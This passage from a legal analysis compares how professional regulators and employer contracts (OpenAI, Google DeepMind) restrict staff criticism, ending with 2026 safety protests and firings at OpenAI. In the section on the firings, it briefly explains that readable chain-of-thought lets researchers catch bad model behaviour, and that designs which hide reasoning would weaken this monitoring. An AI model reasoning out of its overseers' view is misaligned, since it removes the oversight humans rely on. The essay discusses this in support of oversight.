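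Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. *The Strom decision is not about freedom of speech* (2020), by the law firm Ng Ariss Fong, argues that the case is about giving full reasons. On that reading, the committee could have fined Strom if it had discussed the context at length. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Victory for free expression in Saskatchewan nursing Court of Appeal decision* (2020) treats the ruling as protecting free expression, though the foundation had intervened in the case and had an interest in presenting it as a victory. The judgment supports the foundation's view more than the firm's, because a longer explanation would not turn a balanced post into misconduct. But the court left regulators free to punish speech it would consider unbalanced.

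An AI engineer would face two problems that Strom did not, because the engineer would be criticising her own employer and using its data. Strom criticised a care home where she did not work, and she knew about the care through her family, so she owed the home no duty of confidence as an employee.

### Peterson and the coaching order

Peterson stopped seeing patients in 2017 but remained registered with the College of Psychologists of Ontario and publicly described himself as a clinical psychologist. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Peterson v. College of Psychologists of Ontario* (2023) lists the statements that led to the case, all from the first half of 2022. On a podcast, he called a former client "vindictive" and, while discussing air pollution and child deaths, said "it's just poor children". On Twitter, he called a city councillor an "appalling self-righteous moralizing thing",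 said that a plus-sized model on a magazine cover was not beautiful, and called the surgeon who operated on the actor Elliot Page a "criminal physician".

None of this was a safety warning. The remark about Page's surgeon came closest to professional criticism, because it accused a member of another health profession of wrongdoing. But Peterson did not explain what the surgeon had done wrong, and the College's panel called the word "criminal" inflammatory and unprofessional.

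The College had advised Peterson in 2020 to express his opinions in a respectful tone. In 2022 its panel dropped two complaints, including one about a tweet that told a person worried about overpopulation, "You're free to leave at any point," and asked him to accept coaching to address the others. Peterson refused, saying his family, his publisher's editors and other advisers were already helping him with his tone. The panel replied that these people were neither independent nor checking his statements against the profession's standards. In November 2022 it ordered him to complete the coaching within twelve months of starting the process, at his own expense and to the coach's satisfaction. If he failed, he could face disciplinary proceedings for misconduct.

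Three judges upheld the order in August 2023. Justice Paul Schabas wrote that the panel had weighed Peterson's freedom of expression against its duty to protect the public, and that the order had a "minimal impact" on that freedom because it was not disciplinary and left him free to discuss controversial topics. The judges deferred to the panel's assessment of how much harm the statements might do, partly because most of the panel's members were psychologists, according to Fasken's *Lessons from Jordan Peterson's Off-Duty Tweets* (2023). Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal in January 2024, and the Supreme Court of Canada (2024) did the same that August.

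The court's view that the order was minor is debatable, because Peterson could not simply attend the coaching and ignore the advice. He needed a final report saying that he had dealt with the College's concerns. A board for AI engineers could likewise order coaching after a complaint about an engineer's interview. It would not have to prove that her warning was wrong, and it could charge her with misconduct for refusing to change how she spoke.

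### Alberta's limits on regulators

Alberta's government responded to the case with the Regulated Professions Neutrality Act, which supporters call the "Peterson law". It became law in December 2025. Premier Danielle Smith argued that no professional should fear losing a licence over a personal opinion, a social media post or an interview outside working hours, according to Western Standard's *Alberta's 'Peterson law' begins staged rollout in regulated professions*.

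As ministers introduced it, the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Regulated Professions Neutrality Act* (2025) forbids regulators to punish members for expressive conduct outside the practice of their profession. Expressive conduct means any activity or communication that conveys meaning, except physical violence and damage to property. Regulators can punish it only if another law expressly allows this and the conduct is also on a short list. The list covers threats of violence, conduct that led to a criminal conviction, several kinds of sexual misconduct, misuse of a professional position with intent to harm an identifiable person, and breaches of professional boundaries with clients, patients or students. Regulators can still punish members who disclose information about clients, patients or students.

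The Act also stops regulators from requiring training in cultural competency, unconscious bias or diversity, equity and inclusion. Any other required training must relate to competence or ethical standards. A regulator could presumably still require an AI engineer to study safety testing.

Whether the Act would protect her warning depends on what counts as practising the profession. The broad definition includes anything a member does in her professional capacity that is related to the profession. An engineer who told a newspaper, as an engineer, that her company's model had failed its tests could easily fall within that definition, and the ban on punishment would then not apply. The Act most clearly protects off-duty opinions unrelated to a member's work, and gives much less protection to a warning that is valuable because of that work. Strom would have had a good argument, since she was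 on leave and writing about her family, though a regulator might have pointed out that she had told readers she was a nurse. Even Peterson might have had some trouble, because he had told the College that he was "still practicing in that more diffuse and broader manner" through his public work.

The Act's less noticed rule on appeals could help the AI engineer more. When a member appeals on Charter grounds, the court must apply a standard of correctness, so it can replace the regulator's decision with its own. Government of Alberta's *Regulated Professions Neutrality Act* (2025), a fact sheet, explains that the court owes the regulator no deference. The standard removes the advantage the Ontario panel had against Peterson, and it applies whether or not the member was practising at the time. An engineer whose interview counted as professional work could still ask a judge to decide independently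 whether the punishment violated her freedom of expression.

The Act took effect on 1 September 2026 for lawyers, tradespeople and many others, according to the Government of Alberta's *Protecting freedom of expression for regulated professionals*. It will apply to teachers from January 2027 and to health professionals from August 2027. The Government of Alberta's *Regulated professions in scope* (2026) lists professional engineers and information systems professionals, but the Act will protect them only once a separate statute, the Professional Governance Act, applies to their regulators. APEGA (2025), the province's engineering regulator, expected the transition to that statute to continue into early 2027, and APEGA's *Transfer of ASET Professional Technologists* gives March 2027 as the expected date for its own transition. On that timetable, Alberta's engineers do not yet have the new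 protection. The Act will not protect AI staff who belong to no regulated profession, and it does not stop an employer from dismissing anyone.

### Polish doctors who criticised colleagues

Polish doctors must belong to a medical chamber, whose courts can discipline them under the profession's Code of Medical Ethics. Article 52 of the code required doctors to take special care when giving opinions about another doctor's work and barred them from publicly discrediting a colleague in any way, with no exception for true criticism.

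Ryszard Frankowicz, a gynaecologist, wrote a report for a patient that criticised the patient's treatment by another doctor. The medical courts found that Frankowicz had breached the principle of solidarity between doctors, and reprimanded him. He applied to the European Court of Human Rights in 1999 and won in *Frankowicz v. Poland* (2008).

The Court accepted that patients' need to trust their doctors could justify some solidarity within the profession. But patients are also entitled to a second opinion and an objective assessment of their treatment. Frankowicz had given a medical assessment and had not made a gratuitous personal attack. The medical courts had punished him without trying to find out whether he was right. In the Court's view, a ban on all criticism of colleagues would discourage doctors from telling patients the truth about their treatment, and so endanger patients' health,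 which the profession exists to protect.

Helena Sosinowska, a specialist in lung diseases, criticised her superior's decisions about the diagnosis and treatment of patients on their hospital ward. The medical courts reprimanded her under the same article of the code. In *Sosinowska v. Poland* (2011), the Court again found that the punishment violated freedom of expression. It held that her criticism concerned a matter of public interest, and faulted the medical courts for not considering whether it was accurate or justified.

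Sosinowska's case is the closest of these to an AI engineer's. She worked for the institution concerned and disagreed with her superior on a technical question, and other people faced the consequences if she was right. But her dispute began inside the hospital, and Frankowicz had written his criticism for his patient, so neither judgment decides what a regulator may do to someone who takes confidential records to a newspaper. European whistleblower law deals with that question more directly, though mostly in disputes with employers.

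Poland's Constitutional Tribunal considered the same article in April 2008, after a complaint from a doctor disciplined by the medical courts for statements to the press. It held that the article violated the constitution insofar as it prohibited truthful public statements about another doctor's work when the public interest justified them. The rest of the article remained in force, so medical courts could still punish doctors for false claims or for abuse that served no public purpose.

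This ruling is the most direct authority for public dissent, because it concerned what a doctor had told the press. But it protects truthful statements, and an AI engineer's warning is partly a prediction. She would be safest if she reported the result and labeled her prediction as one. The Canadian rule in *Groia* suits the prediction better, because it requires her to have had a reasonable basis but not to have been right.

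### Compulsory membership in Belgium

The European Court had earlier approved compulsory professional bodies in principle. In *Le Compte, Van Leuven and De Meyere v. Belgium* (1981), three doctors challenged the Belgian Ordre des médecins, which had suspended them. Every practising doctor had to join the Ordre. One of the three, Herman Le Compte, had given a magazine interview that the Ordre considered undignified publicity.

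The Court held that forcing doctors to join the Ordre did not violate their freedom of association. The legislature had created the Ordre to supervise medical practice in the public interest, so it was a public institution rather than an association covered by that freedom. The Court might have ruled differently if Belgium had prevented doctors from forming their own associations, but Belgium had not. A European country could therefore probably require AI engineers to join a professional body, as long as it also let them form a rival group that criticised that body.

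The doctors won on another point. Because a suspension took away their right to practise, the Convention entitled them to a public hearing before a tribunal that could examine both the facts and the law. The Ordre's appeal body had heard the cases in private, and Belgium's highest court sat in public but could not re-examine the facts. An AI engineer facing suspension over an interview could use this right to make her board hear the evidence about the model in public.

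The judgment shows that compulsory membership can be lawful, but it did not decide whether the Ordre could punish Le Compte for what he had told the magazine. A member who accepts compulsory membership can still object to a rule against criticism.

### Regulators' concern for public trust

Health regulators have a serious argument for restricting public criticism. Patients usually can't judge whether a nurse or doctor is right about a hospital, and a frightening but mistaken claim may lead them to avoid treatment they need. The critic may have heard only one side, and the people she criticises often can't reply without discussing a patient's confidential records. A licence also makes the public more likely to believe her, so a regulator has some reason to insist that she check her facts.

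Saskatchewan's appeal court accepted that protecting public confidence in nurses is an important aim, and the European Court accepted that trust between doctors and patients matters, but both objected to the assumption that any criticism would damage that trust. The Saskatchewan committee assumed that Strom's post had harmed public confidence without asking how a reader would take it, and the Polish medical courts treated criticism as harmful whether or not it was accurate. The Saskatchewan and European courts both pointed out that silence can also harm patients, who have no other way to learn about bad care.

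The Ontario court was more generous to the regulator. It let the College's panel act on the risks it had identified, including loss of trust in psychology and harm to the people Peterson insulted, without showing that anyone had been harmed. The difference is easier to defend because Peterson only had to take coaching and was free to make the same arguments politely. If the panel had punished him for a political opinion, a risk of lost trust would have been a much weaker justification.

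The argument applies less well to AI companies than to hospitals. If a frontier developer thinks an engineer has misread a test, it can publish the test and explain her mistake without violating a patient's privacy. People's health also doesn't usually depend on continuing to use a model while the dispute is unresolved. An AI board would have a better case for discipline if the disclosure itself was dangerous, for example if an engineer published the prompts that made a model give harmful answers. The board could prohibit such disclosures without prohibiting criticism.

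### Why Strom and the Polish doctors won

Strom and the Polish doctors spoke about patient care, which the courts regarded as a matter of public interest. An AI engineer's warning about a model that millions of people may use would very likely qualify too, but that would not by itself protect the engineer from discipline. Peterson also spoke about matters of public interest, such as overpopulation and air pollution, but the College objected to how he expressed himself.

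Tone mattered most where the regulator could separate it from the message. The courts could uphold Doré's reprimand without deciding whether the judge had treated him unfairly, and the order that Peterson undergo coaching without deciding whether he was right about overpopulation. This gives a hostile panel a safer way to pursue a dissenter. If an engineer wrote that her manager had "lied to get the model out", the panel could ignore her test results and charge her with insulting him, but if she wrote that the model had exceeded the company's limit in a particular test, the panel would have to address that result.

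The Saskatchewan court and the European Court ruled against the regulators partly because the regulators had not shown that the critics were wrong, or had not even asked whether they were. Neither court established that the critics were right, so the burden of proof fell on the body that wanted to punish. Medical regulators can meet that burden by examining a patient's records. An AI board would need the company's test data, and unless the law let it demand that data, it would have to judge the engineer's warning on whatever her employer chose to hand over.

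The European judgments could matter in Britain if the government adopted the BCS proposal to make Chartered status a licence to practise. Striking an engineer off would then be a public function, so the Human Rights Act would probably require BCS panels to respect freedom of expression under the Convention. A panel that applied the BCS's disrepute rule without examining whether an engineer's warning was accurate would repeat the mistake that led to the two judgments against Poland.

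## Contracts that forbid criticism: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Strom and the Polish doctors could challenge their punishments in court because public regulators had imposed them under statute. An AI company can restrict what its staff say without a regulator, by putting a non-disparagement clause in a contract. OpenAI asked staff to sign a lifelong clause when they left, and Google DeepMind put a lifelong clause in the contracts of some of its British staff.

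### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Employees earned the units gradually, and would normally expect to keep those that had vested when they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI's termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release, which is an agreement to give up legal claims against an employer, or lose their vested units. The release included a promise never to criticise OpenAI, and employees could not reveal that they had made it.

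An employer that sues a critic has to persuade a court, but OpenAI could have cancelled the units itself, leaving the former employee to sue for their return. The company also controlled when people could sell their units, so it could make them hard to turn into cash without cancelling them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the agreement, although he expected to lose units worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not promised to keep the terms secret, he could say publicly what he had given up. Few people could afford to do the same. Those who signed could not explain their silence, so nobody knows how many warnings the agreements prevented.

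Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take it back. The documents make his explanation less convincing, although he may have signed them without reading them closely. On 23 May, within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

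Anthropic, a rival developer, had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, though it said they never put vested equity at risk. Sam McCandlish wrote in an online comment, *Hey all, Anthropic cofounder here*, that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, regardless of any secrecy clause. One signatory replied, objecting to any suggestion that the old terms had been ambiguous, since his agreement explicitly barred him from discussing its existence. He added that Anthropic had since released him from it.

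### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law, which focuses on illegal activity, would not cover many of the risks that worried them because those risks were not yet regulated.

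The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. First, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested pay. Second, it would set up an anonymous process for raising concerns about risks with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise these concerns with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

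The fourth commitment goes furthest, and companies have the strongest grounds for resisting it, because an employee who disagrees with an answer may sincerely believe that the process has failed. The signatories accepted part of this objection, agreeing that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they thought staff should remain free to go public.

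No frontier developer is known to have adopted all four commitments. OpenAI met much of the first when it dropped its exit terms, and later in 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns that included an anonymous hotline. Anthropic promised in October 2024 that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clauses existed. According to McCandlish, it also had an anonymous internal line for reporting breaches of its safety policy. That line would meet the second commitment only if it also reached regulators and an independent organisation. No company is known to have accepted the fourth commitment, the one that would cover an engineer who gave her test results to a newspaper.

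### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, signed a confidentiality agreement in 2024 with a clause that restricted criticism. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch says he objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work, and on 21 October he posted the clause on X. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and that it made no exception for protected disclosures.

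On the same day, the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had just resigned. She said that, in principle, she could not criticise Google "for the duration of my life". She still criticised its work with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to what Google was already doing, not to a future in which AI turns against humanity.

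Liguori had tried to object internally. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that she wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss an Israeli government contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She said the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. Google told the BBC that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. In IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Liguori disagreed that staff felt safe to speak: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak."

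Her interview prompted other British staff to read their own contracts, and some found the same clause. One employee told the Washington Post that dozens of people had joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. The Post read a contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared action by the company. That contract's ban on criticism continued after employment and had no end date, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), Spider's Web's Polish account of the Post's report. The clause's existence is well documented, and Google did not deny it, but the number of people who signed it is unknown.

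On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, including by "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". New employees can therefore criticise Google after they leave, but not while they work there. Existing contracts still contain the lifelong ban. The staff who protested want Google to delete it from those contracts too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

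Spider's Web notes that a promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than deleting it. English courts can sometimes hold a company to such a promise if someone has relied on it, but a former employee would have to prove what the executive said and whom the promise covered. Liguori and Kirsch spoke out before Google made the promise, so they could not have been relying on it. The company might also be able to give notice that it will enforce the clause in future. OpenAI gave its former employees more certainty by releasing them from the obligation itself.

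### Section 43J and the fear of a lawsuit

British law limits what Google could do with the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The section also covers former workers. To be protected, a disclosure must contain information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a failure listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. Further conditions depend on who receives the disclosure.

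Kirsch was therefore right that his agreement needed an exception for protected disclosures, but the law provides one even if the contract doesn't. If the engineer in the example reported her failed test to a suitable regulator and met the conditions for protection, Google could not use the clause against her.

Section 43J voids the clause only "in so far as" it blocks protected disclosures, so the rest survives if it was valid to begin with. Liguori told the BBC that Google's military work made her "feel ashamed to work at Google". This opinion contains no information tending to show a crime or a danger, and much of her criticism concerned contracts that may be lawful. She could perhaps have supported her criticism with information that met the Act's test, but section 43J would probably not protect the statement by itself.

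Kirsch's criticism came closer to a safety warning. He said current models were "not robust enough" for military and classified use, and that Google seemed to have little ability to monitor how the military used them, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. If he gave supporting facts, he could argue that they tended to show a danger to health and safety. But a court would have to examine what he disclosed and to whom, so he could not know before speaking whether that argument would succeed.

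A partly void clause can deter speech because the employee has to predict which parts a court would enforce. If she predicts wrongly, she may have to pay damages and legal costs, while the employer usually loses nothing by writing the clause too broadly. Even a weak claim can be frightening when the employer is rich. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". Breese puts the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at around $3.5 trillion. One of the employees who spoke to the Post doubted that the ban was enforceable and concluded that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

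No public evidence shows why Google adopted the clause, and it may have copied a standard term without thinking about safety warnings. Google is not known to have sued anyone under it. If it tried, it would face obstacles beyond section 43J. A court would award substantial damages only if Google could show that the criticism had caused it a loss. The Human Rights Act also makes it hard to get an order against publication before a trial, because Google would normally have to show that it was likely to win. An engineer with a good lawyer might therefore decide to speak, but one without a lawyer would know only that her contract forbids it.

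The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England, has some power over the people who draft these clauses. It warns solicitors, including those employed by companies, not to use non-disclosure agreements to prevent protected disclosures or to include terms they know to be unenforceable, and solicitors who ignore the warning could face discipline. A professional body with power over one occupation could therefore help members of another to speak. But a solicitor could answer that a general ban on criticism is partly enforceable, and that section 43J already voids it where it would prevent protected disclosures.

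Britain plans to apply the same kind of rule to agreements about harassment and discrimination from January 2027. According to the law firm VWV's *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take Effect* (2026), a clause will be void to the extent that it stops a worker from speaking about either, and the government has confirmed that this includes non-disparagement clauses. The firm says the rule will apply only to new agreements. Khaleej Times' *UK to restrict use of NDAs to silence victims of sexual harassment* (2026) carries an agency report that the reforms will also void clauses in existing agreements. The law firm is probably right about employment contracts, since the agency describes two pieces of legislation together, one of which deals with victims of crime. Either way, the change will not help a DeepMind engineer who warns about an unsafe model.

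### American rules against impeding reports

American securities law goes further than section 43J in one respect, because it can penalise an employer for the agreement itself. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits any action to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement for that purpose.

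In 2015 the SEC applied the rule to KBR, an engineering company that made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. The statement warned that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without approval from KBR's lawyers. KBR paid $130,000 to settle, although the SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from contacting the agency. The SEC treated the warning as harmful because it might deter people from reporting, whereas section 43J is of little use to a British worker until there is a dispute.

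Anonymous whistleblowers relied on this rule in a complaint about OpenAI that the Washington Post reported in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that employees had to give up their right to the payments the SEC makes to successful whistleblowers, and that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

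The SEC is not known to have ruled on the complaint's allegations. Being privately held would not have exempted OpenAI from the rule. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower payments.

The rule protects communication with the SEC about securities violations, so an AI engineer's safety concern would need to affect investors. It might if her company had told investors that it never released models that failed its safety tests, and she found that a released model had failed one. The company could not then lawfully use a contract to stop her from reporting this to the SEC, though the contract could still restrict what she told a newspaper.

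American labour law offers some protection for speech to the public. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces private-sector employees' right to act together, ruled on severance agreements that a hospital called McLaren Macomb had offered to staff it was laying off. The agreements forbade them to make statements to the hospital's employees or the public that could harm its image. The law firm WSGR explains that the Board found that merely offering such terms was unlawful because of their "coercive potential", even if no employee signed an agreement or was sued.

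Jenner & Block's *NLRB Limits Employers’ Use of Non-Disparagement and Confidentiality Provisions* explains that the hospital's employees had this protection because the clauses tended to interfere with their rights under Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act. Section 7 mostly protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions. The DeepMind staff's group discussion of the clause would have fitted this description well if they had worked in the United States, but one engineer's warning that a model is dangerous to its users fits it poorly. The Act also excludes supervisors, which could leave out the senior researchers who know most about a model. The Board's position can also change with its membership, and in February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly.

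### Secrets and opinions

Companies have better reasons for confidentiality than for banning criticism. A frontier developer needs to protect its model weights, security arrangements and customer data, along with any prompts that make a model give dangerous answers. A confidentiality clause can protect all of these without mentioning the company's reputation.

Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses forbid different things. An employee who revealed an unreleased model's excellent test scores would break confidentiality without disparaging anyone. If she said after the release that the company had rushed it, she would disparage the company without revealing a secret. When Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI, the press had already reported the main terms of the agreement, so a company would not need to forbid such a remark to protect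 its secrets.

Some non-disparagement clauses may still be justified. Jenner & Block notes that employers have used them, along with confidentiality terms, to settle disputes. An employee suing over unpaid wages may accept extra money in return for silence, and may want the employer to promise not to criticise her either. OpenAI's exit terms were harder to justify because people could lose units they had already earned. DeepMind's clause was part of its employment terms, so it restricted people before there was any dispute to settle.

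Spider's Web makes the more general argument for employers that criticising her company does not make an employee an impartial judge. She may misjudge a risk, lack part of the context or simply oppose a lawful business decision. The public therefore has good reason to treat her claims with caution, and the company has good reason to answer them. This doesn't justify a lifelong ban on criticism, since the company's executives have interests of their own and remain free to praise its products.

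Removing non-disparagement clauses would not solve the problem entirely, because confidentiality clauses can also be very broad. The law professors Hrdy and Seaman explain in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* that trade secret law covers only trade secrets, while a contract can cover whatever the parties agree. A company could therefore define every internal test result as confidential, including one with no commercial value that it wanted to hide only to avoid embarrassment.

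Even without a non-disparagement clause, the engineer's confidentiality agreement could still stop her from showing a newspaper the failed test results. For this reason, the Right to Warn letter asks for the fourth commitment as well as the first.

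## Dismissals, resignations and staff organisation in 2026

Staff at other companies besides Google DeepMind also criticised their employers in 2026. Between July and October, more than a thousand people at frontier developers publicly called for slower or safer AI development, and few of them are known to have suffered for it. The main exceptions are three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers say this was a pretext.

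### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies issued an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, who signed it while at OpenAI, wrote that 1,386 people had signed, in a post that appears in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of everyone employed at a frontier developer. Nobody had to reveal a secret to sign, and a company that dismissed every signatory might have lost a noticeable part of its workforce.

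Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the company and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. He said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had worried him more and more until "eventually it kind of snapped". One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". Anthropic could no longer dismiss him, and its 2024 promise prevented it from using a non-disparagement clause against him.

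Evan Hubinger took a bigger risk because he was still a safety researcher at Anthropic. He wrote on X that Coxon was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch, still at Google DeepMind and bound by its ban on criticism, wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, gathered video testimonies from current staff. No employer is known to have disciplined Hubinger, Steele or Kirsch for these statements.

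Their chief executives soon said something similar. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Their support for the idea did not mean they accepted everything their staff had asked for. Hubinger had posted four days before Amodei's essay, so he could not rely on his chief executive's public agreement.

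These researchers also had unusual bargaining power. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers had driven pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies largely let researchers post their opinions on X. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. The company may be less patient with engineers it could replace in a month.

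### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not identify them, the organisation or the information. The three were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

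All three had publicly criticised the industry or the company. Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had said that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

They had also argued with colleagues over two technical matters, according to a Journal article from later in October, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. One was how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Current models reason in writing before they answer, and this "chain of thought" helps researchers catch bad behaviour. Some AI companies were discussing designs that would do more of the reasoning internally. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others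 at OpenAI wrote a similar one, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

The other matter was access for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, the main technical contact for METR, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

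On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

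By their accounts, the company gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak says it objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies the accusation in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work, had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, and reported it herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem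 with the access itself, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is particularly unclear.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source of The Information's article and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their worry that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with their recommendations and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe the breach.

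Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said on the day of the first report that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed.

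Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether it had a good reason for the firings. The three researchers and Greenblatt all deny leaking, and no public evidence contradicts them. But OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told the Journal that Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the firings. thezvi accepts that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to keep such evidence private, although he thinks most outside commentators believed the researchers. Balesni allowed for a less sinister explanation, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wishes it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

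### Why these three and not the others

OpenAI's account fits a rule that staff may voice opinions but may not share internal information. Hubinger's estimate that AI might kill everyone contained no company secret, and neither did the petition. OpenAI took no action against Balesni and Korbak when they posted equally alarming opinions, but acted when it suspected them of sharing its model designs. Under this rule, the engineer in the example could tell a newspaper that she thinks her company is moving too fast, but would risk her job by showing a reporter the failed test.

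However, a company that wanted to remove its critics would also accuse them of mishandling information, because that charge is easier to defend. OpenAI's investigators interviewed other staff besides the three, and evidence of how the company treated other employees could help test its explanation. The charge would look like a pretext if colleagues who had never criticised the company also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if it dismissed or disciplined everyone who did this. There is no public information on whether either happened.

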